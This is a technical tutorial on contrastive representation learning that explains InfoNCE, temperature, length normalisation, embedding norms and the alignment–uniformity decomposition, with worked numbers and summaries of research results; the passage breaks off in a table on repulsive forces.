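# Contrastive learning: why its encoders are deterministic and how uniformity spreads embeddings over the hypersphere

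## What a contrastive encoder is trained to do

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, on unlabelled data. The encoder takes an input x, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns its embedding f(x), a fixed-length list of numbers. Training gradually adjusts the encoder until two versions of the same item mostly get similar embeddings and different items mostly get dissimilar ones. Labels are unnecessary because training only requires knowing which inputs belong together.

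The method took its present form between 2018 and 2021. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), van den Oord, Li and Vinyals trained networks to predict later parts of a recording, an image or a text from earlier ones, and named the method's usual loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) InfoNCE. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced SimCLR, which reduced the method for images to a few standard parts. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues used 400 million images with accompanying text to train CLIP, which embeds pictures and words in the same space.

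Many search programs now use such embeddings. The program embeds every document once in advance, then embeds each query and returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model with 744 million parameters that handles text, images, audio and video together, so a typed question can find a moment in a video. The model's several training losses include one of the InfoNCE type.

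### Pairs and similarities

SimCLR, a simple example of contrastive training, takes a batch of N photographs and makes two randomly altered versions of each, called views, by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch are that pair's negatives. In the largest batch that Chen and colleagues tried, 8,192 photographs, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives. CLIP uses photographs that already have captions. A photograph and its own caption form a positive pair, and the captions of the other photographs in the batch are the negatives.

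The choice of alterations largely determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Two patches cut from one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. A network that sees only cropped views could therefore match them by colour and learn little about their content. Distorting the colours prevents this. The negatives also have a weakness, because nobody checks whether they show different things. Photographs of two different cats count as negatives for each other, just as photographs of a cat and a lorry do.

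To compare two embeddings, the program first divides each vector by its length. This step, called L2 normalisation, keeps only the vector's direction and places it on the unit hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length one in d dimensions. This set is a circle for d = 2 and the surface of a ball for d = 3; EmbeddingGemma 2 has d = 768. The dot product of two normalised vectors is called their cosine similarity because it equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors are identical, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The squared straight-line distance between the two points is 2 minus twice the similarity, so more similar vectors are closer together on the sphere.

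SimCLR puts a small extra network between its encoder and the loss, and users discard it after training. Statements about what InfoNCE does to embeddings apply directly to the vectors that enter the loss, which come from this extra network rather than straight from the encoder.

### InfoNCE as a classification problem

Take one view, the anchor. Write s⁺ for its similarity to its positive partner and s₁, …, s_M for its similarities to M negatives. The InfoNCE loss for this anchor is

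$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

where τ is a positive number, the temperature. Training minimises the average of this quantity over all anchors. Some formulas are easier to read with β = 1/τ, so that the similarities get multiplied by β instead of divided by τ.

The fraction is a softmax: it exponentiates the score of each candidate and divides by the total, which turns M + 1 scores into M + 1 probabilities. Van den Oord and colleagues read the loss accordingly as the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier. The classifier sees M + 1 candidates, exactly one of which is the true partner, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the right one. An image classifier with fixed categories minimises the same expression. Here the "categories" are the candidates that happen to be in the batch, and they change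 at every step. (The same paper shows that the ideal score for a candidate is proportional to a density ratio, a fact that becomes useful for estimating how common an input is.)

If the encoder gives every input the same embedding, a failure known as collapse, all candidates tie. With M negatives, the right candidate then gets probability 1/(M + 1), and the loss is log(M + 1), no better than guessing. For 16,382 negatives, that is about 9.7. Collapse would minimize a loss that only pulled positive pairs together, but the negatives in the denominator keep the contrastive loss high when the encoder collapses.

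Now some numbers. Let the positive similarity be 0.9 and let there be three negatives, with similarities 0.1, 0 and −0.2.

| Candidate | Similarity s | exp(s/τ), τ = 0.5 | Probability, τ = 0.5 | exp(s/τ), τ = 0.1 | Probability, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive partner | 0.9 | 6.05 | 67.7% | 8,103 | 99.95% |
| Negative | 0.1 | 1.22 | 13.7% | 2.72 | 0.03% |
| Negative | 0 | 1.00 | 11.2% | 1.00 | 0.01% |
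| Negative | −0.2 | 0.67 | 7.5% | 0.14 | 0.002% |

The loss is −log 0.677, or about 0.39, at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1 it is about 0.0005.

### What the temperature changes

The two halves of the table use the same embeddings and differ only in temperature, which sets how large a gap in similarity is needed to make the partner nearly certain. The partner's similarity exceeds the nearest negative's by 0.8, which makes the partner about 5 times as probable as that negative at τ = 0.5 and about 3,000 times as probable at τ = 0.1. Loss values from runs at different temperatures are therefore a poor guide to which encoder is better.

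The temperature also affects how much this anchor contributes to further training. At τ = 0.5 the classifier still gives the negatives noticeable probability, so training keeps pushing them away from the anchor, even those already at right angles to it or beyond. At τ = 0.1 the anchor contributes almost nothing. If the nearest negative's similarity to the anchor rises from 0.1 to 0.85, the loss doubles to 0.78 at τ = 0.5 but grows about a thousandfold, to 0.47, at τ = 0.1. A low temperature therefore makes the loss depend very little on distant negatives and strongly on close ones.

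Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, put this in a formula. Of the total push that an anchor exerts on its negatives, the share that falls on negative i is

$$r_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

In the original example, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the share of the push on the negative at 0.1 from 42% to 71% and reduces the share on the negative at −0.2 from 23% to under 4%. As τ approaches zero, the nearest negative receives all of the push, and as τ grows without limit, all negatives receive an equal push. Both extremes did badly in Wang and Liu's experiments, and the model learned nothing useful in the zero-temperature limit.

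Choosing a temperature between the extremes involves a trade-off, because the nearest negatives are often the mislabelled ones, such as the other cat. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Wang and Liu found that τ = 0.07 spread the embeddings more evenly, whereas τ = 0.2 left visible clusters of related images. Radford and colleagues let training adjust CLIP's temperature along with the model's weights, starting from τ = 0.07, and capped β at 100 because training became unstable above that.

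### Points on a globe

When d = 3, the hypersphere is the surface of a globe, and each embedding is a point on it. The distribution of these points over a whole dataset, regardless of which input each point came from, is the marginal distribution of the embeddings. If it is uniform, regions of equal area hold equal shares of the points. Under collapse, all the points coincide. In a milder failure called dimensional collapse, the embeddings span only some of the available dimensions, as they would if all the points lay on the equator.

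On a sphere in several hundred dimensions, unlike on a globe, two points chosen at random are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, as seen from the center. An even spread therefore gives unrelated inputs similarities near 0, not near −1.

A second kind of pattern is a patch of pins that is densest around one town and thins out equally in all directions. The standard description of such a patch is the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of the bell curve. Its density at a point z is

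$$p(z) = C(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot z}$$

Here μ is the mean direction (the town), κ is the concentration, and C(κ) is the constant that makes the total probability equal one. At κ = 0 the patch covers the whole globe evenly. At κ = 10 the density a quarter of the way round the globe from the town is about 22,000 times lower than in the town, and as κ grows without limit the patch shrinks to a point. The exponent is a cosine similarity times a constant, as it is in InfoNCE. With β in place of κ, each exponential term in the loss is the density of a vMF patch centred on the anchor, up to the factor C.

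### One pin or a patch

A deterministic encoder gives each input one fixed embedding, even when the input is ambiguous. If a photograph is so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog, the encoder has to place it among the cats, among the dogs, or somewhere in between, where a sharp picture of a third animal might also be. *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh et al., 2018) studies the same problem with pairs of handwritten digits. When most of the first digit is covered, the pair might be 17 or 47. A point embedding lands near one of those clusters or between them, and its position doesn't show that part of the image was covered.

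A stochastic encoder gives each input a probability distribution, from which the program draws an embedding. A sharp photograph of a cat would get a tight patch among the cats, and the blurred one a wide patch covering both cats and dogs. In *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) use vMF patches. Their encoder outputs a mean direction and a κ for every image, with a low κ for an ambiguous one. A single vMF patch has only one peak, so it cannot give high probability to both cats and dogs and low probability to everything between them. Oh and colleagues handled that case with a mixture of two bell curves.

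Random cropping and blurring during training vary the encoder's input, but the encoder itself is deterministic. Two crops of one photograph can map to different points, but the same crop always maps to the same point. The marginal distribution of embeddings can also be broad, even uniform over the hypersphere, while each input maps to a single point.

Knowing the width of the patch would help users judge when to trust an embedding. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by embedding the names of the possible classes and picking the closest. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) observes that single points work well for this and for search but give no estimate of how reliable the answer is. It distinguishes two sources of unreliability. The query "a pet" fits pictures of both cats and dogs, and more training data would not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty,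 which lies in the input itself, as with the blurred photograph. The other source is unfamiliar input, since even a clear sketch of a cat may cause trouble if the model never saw sketches in training. CLIP-type embeddings are commonly used to detect such inputs, but raw similarity is a poor guide there too. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) describes scores that are overconfident because of spurious correlations and shortcut cues.

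Almost everyone trains deterministic encoders, even though they discard something that people want. Part of the reason is that an ordinary network computes one output for each input. But this doesn't explain why training with InfoNCE favours one point per input even for an encoder that could output a patch. The InfoNCE formula would work just as well on embeddings drawn from patches, and it contains no explicit penalty on the patches' width.

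The other question is why a loss that compares each anchor with only a handful of candidates should spread a whole dataset evenly over a sphere. The uniform distribution doesn't appear in the formula, but Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that with unlimited negatives the loss splits into two terms. One measures how close positive pairs are (alignment), and the other measures how evenly the embeddings are spread overall (uniformity). Schechter Vera and colleagues added a separate term for uniformity when training EmbeddingGemma 2, partly so that the embeddings would survive rounding to fewer bits and allow fast approximate search.

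## SimCLR with and without length normalisation

Embeddings lie on the unit hypersphere only because the program divides each vector by its length before computing the loss. Contrastive learning could work without this step, because the classifier inside InfoNCE needs one score per candidate, and the dot product of two raw vectors would supply it. SimCLR was trained both with and without the division, so we can compare the results to see what this step changes. Below, z is the network's raw output vector, ‖z‖ is its length, and u = z/‖z‖ is the embedding.

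### A shortcut through length

Dividing the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by the partner's term gives an equivalent form of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-(s^{+}-s_i)/\tau}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the gaps between the partner's score and the negatives' scores. Suppose that the scores are raw dot products and that the encoder already ranks every anchor's partner first, so that all gaps are positive. Now multiply every vector by the same number c. Every dot product grows by a factor of c², and so does every gap:

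$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \log\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-c^{2}(s^{+}-s_i)/\tau}\right)$$

As c grows, each exponential shrinks towards zero, and so does the loss. The angles between the vectors stay the same, so the encoder is no better at telling images apart than before.

In the earlier example the partner scored 0.9 and the three negatives 0.1, 0 and −0.2, for a loss of 0.39 at τ = 0.5. If those scores are raw dot products, doubling every vector's length cuts the loss to 0.0026, and tripling it cuts the loss to less than a millionth. Multiplying every length by √5, about 2.24, gives 0.0005, the same loss as the original vectors had at τ = 0.1. This is because multiplying the lengths by c multiplies the gaps between scores by c², which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c². Without normalisation, training can therefore lower the effective temperature below the value the researcher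 chose by lengthening the vectors. In Wang and Liu's experiments, the model learned nothing useful in the zero-temperature limit.

Real encoders sometimes score a negative above the partner. The gap is then negative, and longer vectors raise the loss. But lengths can differ between inputs, so training can still lengthen the vectors of the easy ones. Face-recognition researchers found this problem before SimCLR existed. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) describes networks whose training lowered a softmax loss by lengthening the vectors of easy photographs and neglecting the hard ones. It solves this by fixing the vector length for every face.

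With all lengths fixed at one, a partner's similarity can exceed a negative's by at most 2, so the loss has a lower bound that depends on τ. A more realistic reference point is an encoder that gives every partner a similarity of 1 and every negative a similarity of 0. With 4,095 negatives, its loss is 6.3 at τ = 0.5 and 0.17 at τ = 0.1. Training can reduce the loss further only by changing the angles between embeddings.

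### The 2020 ablation

Chen and colleagues tested length normalisation in 2020 with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels. Contrastive accuracy is the share of anchors for which the true partner gets the highest score among 4,096 candidates. Linear-probe accuracy is the share of photographs that a linear classifier, trained on the frozen features, assigns to the right class. Entropy measures how evenly the softmax spreads probability over the candidates.

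| Normalisation | τ | Contrastive accuracy | Linear-probe accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.05 | 90.5% | 59.7% | 1.0 |
| Yes | 0.1 | 87.8% | 64.4% | 4.5 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 68.2% | 60.7% | 8.2 |
| Yes | 1 | 59.1% | 58.0% | 8.3 |
| No | 10 | 91.7% | 57.2% | 0.5 |
| No | 100 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 0.5 |

The runs without normalisation did best at the training task and produced the least useful features. The best normalised run was about four percentage points less accurate at picking the right partner, but its features scored more than seven points higher on the probe.

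The entropy column fits the scaling argument. An even spread over 4,096 candidates has an entropy of 8.3, the natural logarithm of 4,096, and the normalised run at τ = 1 reaches this value. At τ = 10 or 100, vectors of length one would give an even flatter softmax. But both runs without normalisation ended with an entropy of 0.5, less than that of an even choice between two candidates, so their raw vectors must have been much longer than one. Raising τ tenfold also changed almost nothing, as expected if the vectors became about three times as long (√10 ≈ 3.2), which would cancel the increase in τ.

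The table also suggests that normalisation is only partly responsible for the improvement. At τ = 1, the normalised encoder beat the others by no more than a point. Normalisation made the temperature a setting that researchers control, and the gain came from setting it well. Normalisation also affects the features only indirectly, because SimCLR normalises the output of the small extra network, whereas the probe uses the layer before that network.

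Newer results are more mixed. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained text-search models with InfoNCE in four ways: normalising both the query and the document, neither, only the query, or only the document. They scored how well each model ordered its top ten results, on a scale to 100. When a model called Contriever started from random weights, normalising both sides scored 24.4 on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, against 13.4 for raw dot products. When it started from its pretrained weights, which already came from contrastive training, normalising both sides scored 41.0, against 43.5 for neither and 44.0 for only the query. On BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning, normalising only the query raised the score from 7.4 to 12.7.

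The shortcut through length therefore seems most harmful to an encoder that doesn't yet have good directions for search. Raw dot products also did badly when Feng and Watanabe started from a general language model with no search training, scoring 15.4 on BEIR against 42.6 with normalisation. The effect of length also depends on the task. In search, the length of a document's embedding can raise or lower its rank for every query, which may be useful if some documents are more specific or informative than others. The length of a query's embedding multiplies all of that query's scores equally, so it can't change their order, but during training it acts as a separate β for each query. When the two sides are interchangeable, as in CLIP, which is trained to match pictures and captions in both directions, normalising both worked best in every case Feng and Watanabe examined.

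### Normalisation does not prevent collapse

Negatives discourage collapse by increasing the loss when different inputs have similar embeddings. Normalisation is often credited with preventing collapse, but an encoder that maps every input to the same unit vector still satisfies the length constraint. Wang and Isola's encoders collapsed when trained on alignment alone, even though all their embeddings had length one.

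A fully collapsed encoder is a point of balance for InfoNCE. The partner and all the negatives lie in the same place, so the pull towards the partner and the push away from the negatives cancel exactly. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens slightly away from that point, for agents that learn to reach a goal. They treat the embeddings as free vectors, not produced by a network, and start them all with a shared component along the goal's embedding plus independent random noise. They prove that, with large batches and a small learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each training step), InfoNCE updates almost certainly remove the shared component completely, provided that the goal is not in the data.

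Once partners rank ahead of negatives, removing a component that all embeddings share lowers the loss. Suppose this component has a length of 0.9. It adds 0.81 to every similarity, for partners and negatives alike, so it cancels out in the softmax. The rest of each unit vector has a length of only 0.44, so its dot products are 19% as large as they would be if it had length one. The loss is therefore the same as if the embeddings had no shared component and the temperature were about five times higher.

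Normalisation plays a secondary role in spreading the embeddings. Because each embedding has a fixed length, a component that all embeddings share takes up length that could otherwise separate them. Without normalisation, training could keep the shared component and enlarge the others.

### The gradient through normalisation

During training, the program computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Normalisation changes this gradient, which affects all of training.

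Imagine moving z by a small amount. The part of the movement along z makes the vector longer or shorter but leaves u where it is, so it has no effect on the loss. The part perpendicular to z turns u, by an angle equal to the size of the movement divided by ‖z‖. Long vectors therefore turn less than short ones for the same movement. In symbols,

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\lVert z \rVert}\left(I - u u^{\top}\right)\nabla_u \mathcal{L}$$

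where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets deletes whatever part of the gradient points along u. For the term that pulls an embedding towards its partner, the size of the gradient at τ = 1 is sin φ/‖z‖, with φ the angle between the two.

A plain gradient step with learning rate γ moves z at right angles to itself. By Pythagoras,

$$\lVert z' \rVert^{2} = \lVert z \rVert^{2} + \gamma^{2}\lVert \nabla_z \mathcal{L} \rVert^{2}$$

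so any step with a nonzero gradient leaves the vector longer than it was. A vector of length 3 that takes a step of size 0.4 ends up with a length of 3.03. The increments get smaller over time, because longer vectors have smaller gradients. If the gradient with respect to u kept a constant size, ‖z‖ would eventually grow only with the fourth root of the number of steps.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, worked out what this does to learning. Length slows it twice over: the gradient is smaller by a factor of ‖z‖, and a step of given size turns the vector by an angle that is smaller by the same factor again. Their theorem considers two partners of equal length ρ at an angle φ. One step on their cosine similarity raises it by less than

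$$\frac{2\gamma \sin^{2}\varphi}{\rho^{2}}$$

For partners 60 degrees apart and γ = 0.1, the limit is 0.15 when the vectors have length 1 and 0.0015 when they have length 10. The longer vectors therefore need about a hundred times as many steps to make the same change.

The formula also includes the angle between partners, so those pointing in almost opposite directions get very small gradients too. To compare the two effects, Draganov and colleagues simulated 500 pairs of points at various lengths and angles and counted the steps until each set converged. Length mattered far more than angle, which made a real difference only close to 180 degrees. In their SimCLR runs, almost no pairs were more than 90 degrees apart by the sixteenth pass through the data.

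Short vectors have the opposite problem. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) points out that normalisation gives them much larger gradients than long ones. Poor photographs of faces usually have short vectors, so training gives these photographs extra weight. This may be useful, but the gradient for a very short vector can be large enough to destabilise training.

### What weight decay changes

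Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step. People usually explain it as a guard against overfitting, but in an encoder with normalised outputs it also affects the speed of learning. Halving the weights of SimCLR's last layer halves every z and leaves the normalised embeddings unchanged, so the loss stays the same. However, the gradient with respect to z doubles, and a movement of a given size turns each vector twice as far. Weight decay thus counteracts the lengthening of z that gradient steps cause.

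Draganov and colleagues added a penalty on length to their simulation to imitate this. With a moderate penalty, pairs that started at lengths 1, 4 and 7 converged in 64, 526 and 1,080 steps. Doubling the penalty cut these to 49, 318 and 610. They conclude that the quadratic dependence on initial length persists, but the slowdown looks milder than quadratic. A quadratic dependence would make the longer vectors 16 and 49 times as slow as the shortest, and with the moderate penalty they were about 8 and 17 times as slow. The difference plausibly arises because the penalty shortens the vectors while they are still turning. With a penalty ten times stronger again, the runs failed, presumably because shrinking the vectors to zero reduced the objective more than aligning the pairs did.

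The same study then trained real encoders with SimCLR and SimSiam. SimSiam uses no negatives and avoids collapse by sending the gradient through only one of the two views. Without weight decay, SimCLR's vectors kept growing. With a suitable amount, they gradually shortened and the embeddings became more useful, but with far too much, both methods collapsed. SimSiam's vectors shrank somewhat even without weight decay, which seems to contradict the Pythagoras argument. That argument assumes each z can move independently, but in a network all the vectors come from the same weights, so an update that would lengthen one image's vector can shorten another's.

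Weight decay acts slowly, so Draganov and colleagues also tried dividing all the network's weights by a constant before training. They measured the results with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the class of the most similar training embeddings.

- For SimSiam on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, dividing by 8 raised accuracy after 100 passes through the data from 40.5% to 50.2%.
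- For SimCLR on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, dividing by 2 raised it from 40.5% to 42.8%. In longer runs of 1,000 passes, dividing by 3 gave 60.1% instead of 56.6%.
- For DINO, a method whose loss doesn't use cosine similarity, dividing by 3 lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 29.0%.

Smaller initial weights did not improve DINO, which suggests that they are not simply better for any network. Multiplying each vector's gradient by ‖z‖, which cancels the division in the formula, raised SimCLR's long-run accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 58.2%. The mechanism therefore appears to be real, but it lowers InfoNCE's accuracy only modestly on balanced data. Some of the gain from correcting it also fades with training. In one set of SimSiam runs with large batches, smaller initial weights raised accuracy by almost 12 points after 100 passes but by only 0.2 points after 500. Gains were larger,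 sometimes above ten points, when some classes had far fewer images than others.

### What the discarded length records

The loss is the same whatever the length of z, and search programs throw the length away. It nevertheless turns out to contain information. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, used it to detect novel images, meaning images unlike those in the training set. Their basic score multiplies the length by the similarity to the nearest training image x_m:

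$$\text{score}(x) = \max_m \left(u(x_m)\cdot u(x)\right)\,\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

A low score marks the image as novel. In the main test, the encoder trained on images of a single class, such as aeroplanes, and then had to distinguish new images of aeroplanes from images of the other classes. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a familiar image scores higher than a novel one, so random guessing would give 50.

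| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 90.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| Length only | 92.7 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Similarity × length | 93.3 | 88.8 | 89.3 |

Length alone beat similarity alone on all three datasets, and combining them added at most about one point to length. These encoders were trained with rotated copies of an image as negatives, but Tack and colleagues saw the same pattern in an ordinary SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The difference in length between its embeddings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images grew during training.

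Their tentative explanation was that the raw vectors of two views lie some distance apart, and lengthening both reduces the angle between them. Two vectors of length 5 whose tips are 2 apart form an angle of 23 degrees, and at length 10 the same separation gives about 11 degrees. This explanation can't be complete, because the gradient at z never points along z and so doesn't push any individual vector outward. Training could still lengthen the vectors through the shared weights.

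Draganov and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of updates. Each gradient step tends to lengthen a vector, so inputs whose features are common in training should end up with longer vectors. They checked this on artificial data with four classes and a small network. Points in crowded regions of the embedding space got longer vectors, and when they made some classes more common, the vectors of those classes grew longer. They then trained SimCLR and SimSiam on one CIFAR dataset and measured the average vector length on both CIFAR datasets, relative to the average for the training images.

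| Method | Training set | Training images | New images, same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SimSiam | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SimSiam | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Unexpected images got shorter vectors in every case. The difference was smallest for SimCLR trained on CIFAR-100, perhaps because less in CIFAR-10's ten classes is new to an encoder trained on 100 kinds of object.

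Within a dataset, vector length was also related to how hard an image was to classify. Draganov and colleagues grouped images by length and found that the nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on the groups with longer vectors. In an earlier project, about 50 people had classified each CIFAR-10 test image, and they also agreed more on the images with longer vectors.

### Why nothing calibrates the length

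The length of a new image's embedding must come from weights that were adjusted for other images, since the new image has never received a gradient step. If it contains features that were common in training, the network responds to it much as it did to the training images with those features, and the embedding is long. An unfamiliar image triggers fewer of these responses, so its embedding is shorter. An ambiguous image may trigger responses that point in different directions and partly cancel. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 10 has a length of about 7.1. This intuition would explain both the novelty results and the human disagreement, but it is unproven. Draganov and colleagues leave open the question of what bounds connect an input's embedding length with its classification accuracy or its distance from the training data.

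The loss doesn't guarantee any such connection. If we multiply each raw vector from a trained encoder by an arbitrary positive number, a different one for every image, the embeddings, similarities and loss all stay the same. The multipliers could even give the most novel images the longest vectors. Feng and Watanabe measured how strongly their training loss responded to changes in length when they normalised both sides, and got values around 10⁻²⁰, which is zero apart from rounding. Any information in the lengths is a by-product of the path that training took.

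The starting weights, the weight decay and the duration of training all change the typical length of an encoder's vectors, so a length of 12 may be high for one encoder and low for another. Lengths can also shift within one encoder. SimSiam's vectors for new CIFAR-10 images were on average 28% shorter than those for its training images, although both came from the same collection, so a cutoff based on the training images would probably flag many ordinary new ones. Rare content and ambiguous content are also both associated with short vectors, so length alone can't distinguish them, and a user may want to treat them differently.

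Using embedding length can also make search results worse if the model hasn't learned a useful length. Feng and Watanabe trained models with the document embedding's length in the score, then compared search results with and without it. For Contriever, keeping the length raised the average score from 27.3 to 33.4. The general language model hadn't learned a useful length even from 503,000 examples, and keeping it made the results worse.

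One response is to add a loss that depends on length, as some stochastic encoders do when they use length to encode the concentration κ. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (2026) does this for a network that labels every pixel of an image. Its contrastive loss uses normalised vectors, while a separate loss on the raw vectors pushes those of known objects to at least a set length ξ and pulls those of unknown objects towards zero. A pixel's anomaly score is then 1 − ‖z‖/ξ, or 0 if the vector is longer than ξ, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Unlike CSI, this method needs examples of unknown objects for training.

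## CIFAR-10 images on a circle: how the loss splits into alignment and uniformity

Embeddings in two dimensions lie on a circle, so a plot can show their whole distribution. In 2020, Wang and Isola used such plots to compare three encoders for CIFAR-10. All three were versions of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, cut down to two outputs. The first kept its random starting weights, the second learned to classify the images from labels, and the third trained without labels on InfoNCE, with τ = 0.5 and 256 negatives for each positive pair.

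Wang and Isola then embedded photographs held out from training. The random network bunched them on one part of the circle. The supervised network formed dense clumps with few points between them. The contrastive network spread the photographs more evenly than the other two and still placed two views of the same photograph close together.

The contrastive embeddings were evenly spread but less useful for classification than the supervised ones. A linear classifier using the two coordinates was right for 57% of photographs with the supervised network, 29% with the contrastive one and 13% with the random one. The two trained networks had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, so the difference between their distributions must come from their training objectives.

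### The loss with unlimited negatives

Let u be the embedding of an anchor, v that of its partner and w₁, …, w_M those of its negatives. The logarithm turns the InfoNCE fraction into a difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta\, u\cdot v + \log\left(e^{\beta u\cdot v} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\beta u\cdot w_i}\right)$$

The sum grows with every added negative, however good the encoder is. When there are many negatives, doubling their number adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. Subtracting log M removes this effect, and it is the same as dividing everything inside the logarithm by M:

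$$\mathcal{L} - \log M = -\beta\, u\cdot v + \log\left(\frac{e^{\beta u\cdot v}}{M} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\beta u\cdot w_i}\right)$$

Now let M grow. The partner's term inside the logarithm is at most e^β/M, so it disappears. The other term is an average over M random draws from the dataset, and by the law of large numbers it approaches the average over the whole dataset. Averaging over all anchors gives the limit in Wang and Isola's Theorem 1:

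$$\mathcal{L}_\infty = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v] + \mathbb{E}_u \log \mathbb{E}_w\, e^{\beta u\cdot w}$$

The first term depends only on how similar partners are. Its minimum is −β, which an encoder reaches when all views of an item have the same embedding.

The second term doesn't involve partners at all. Here u and w are independent draws from the marginal distribution, and the inner average,

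$$g(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\, e^{\beta u\cdot w},$$

measures how crowded the sphere is around u. It reaches its maximum, e^β, when every embedding lies at u.

A loss that compares each anchor with a limited set of candidates can shape the distribution of a whole dataset's embeddings because the negatives are a random sample of the marginal distribution. Dense regions contribute more points to this sample than sparse ones, so over many training steps, pushing anchors away from the negatives pushes them away from wherever embeddings are dense.

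### How many negatives the limit needs

Wang and Isola also proved that the gap between the loss (minus log M) and its limit shrinks at least as fast as M^(−1/2). The average of M independent numbers typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to M^(−1/2). Each number here lies between e^(−β) and e^β, and on that range the logarithm magnifies an error by at most e^β. The partner's leftover term shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/M.

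The gap is often smaller than this bound because overestimates and underestimates of g(u) largely cancel across batches, leaving a remainder proportional to 1/M. With 256 negatives, the loss for an ideal encoder on the ordinary sphere at τ = 0.5 is within about 0.014 of the limit.

At low temperatures, it takes far more negatives for the loss minus log M to approach its limit, where M is the number of negatives. The loss can't be negative, so this difference can't fall below −log M, which is −9.7 for the 16,382 negatives in SimCLR's largest batch. For an ideal encoder with 128 dimensions and τ = 0.07, the limit is about −13.5, and a batch needs at least 700,000 negatives to get close to it.

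Training follows the gradient of the loss, not its value. In *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that, at any fixed setting of the weights, the gradient also converges to that of the limiting loss. Their proof assumes a smooth encoder and independently drawn negatives. It doesn't cover SimCLR, whose negatives are slightly dependent because they come from the same batch as the anchors.

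### Pushes and pulls on one embedding

For a single anchor with M negatives, differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_u \mathcal{L} = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{M} P_i\,(w_i - v)$$

where P_i is the softmax probability of negative i. A gradient step goes the opposite way, towards v and away from each w_i. The push from a negative is proportional to P_i, and therefore to exp(similarity/τ). Wang and Liu point out that the gradient on the partner's similarity is exactly as large as the gradients on all the negatives' similarities added together.

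With P⁺ for the partner's probability and r_i for each negative's share of the total push, the same gradient is

$$\nabla_u \mathcal{L} = \beta\,(1 - P^{+})\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\, w_i - v\right)$$

In the limit of unlimited negatives, 1 − P⁺ equals 1 for every anchor. In a finite batch at low temperature, it is close to zero for anchors whose partner is already identified with near certainty. Apart from sampling noise, such a batch moves each anchor in the same direction as in the limit, but it gives most of the weight to anchors whose partner is still hard to identify. The theorem can therefore predict the direction of training fairly well even where its value for the loss is far off.

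Normalisation keeps the embedding on the circle, so only the part of a push that points along the circle moves it. A negative at angle θ from the anchor pushes the anchor along the circle with a strength proportional to sin θ · exp(β cos θ). The table compares this strength with that of a negative at 90 degrees.

| Angle between anchor and negative | Sideways push, τ = 0.5 | Sideways push, τ = 0.1 |
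|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.2 | 3,300 |
| 20° | 2.2 | 4,100 |
| 40° | 3.0 | 1,400 |
| 60° | 2.4 | 130 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.3 | 0.006 |

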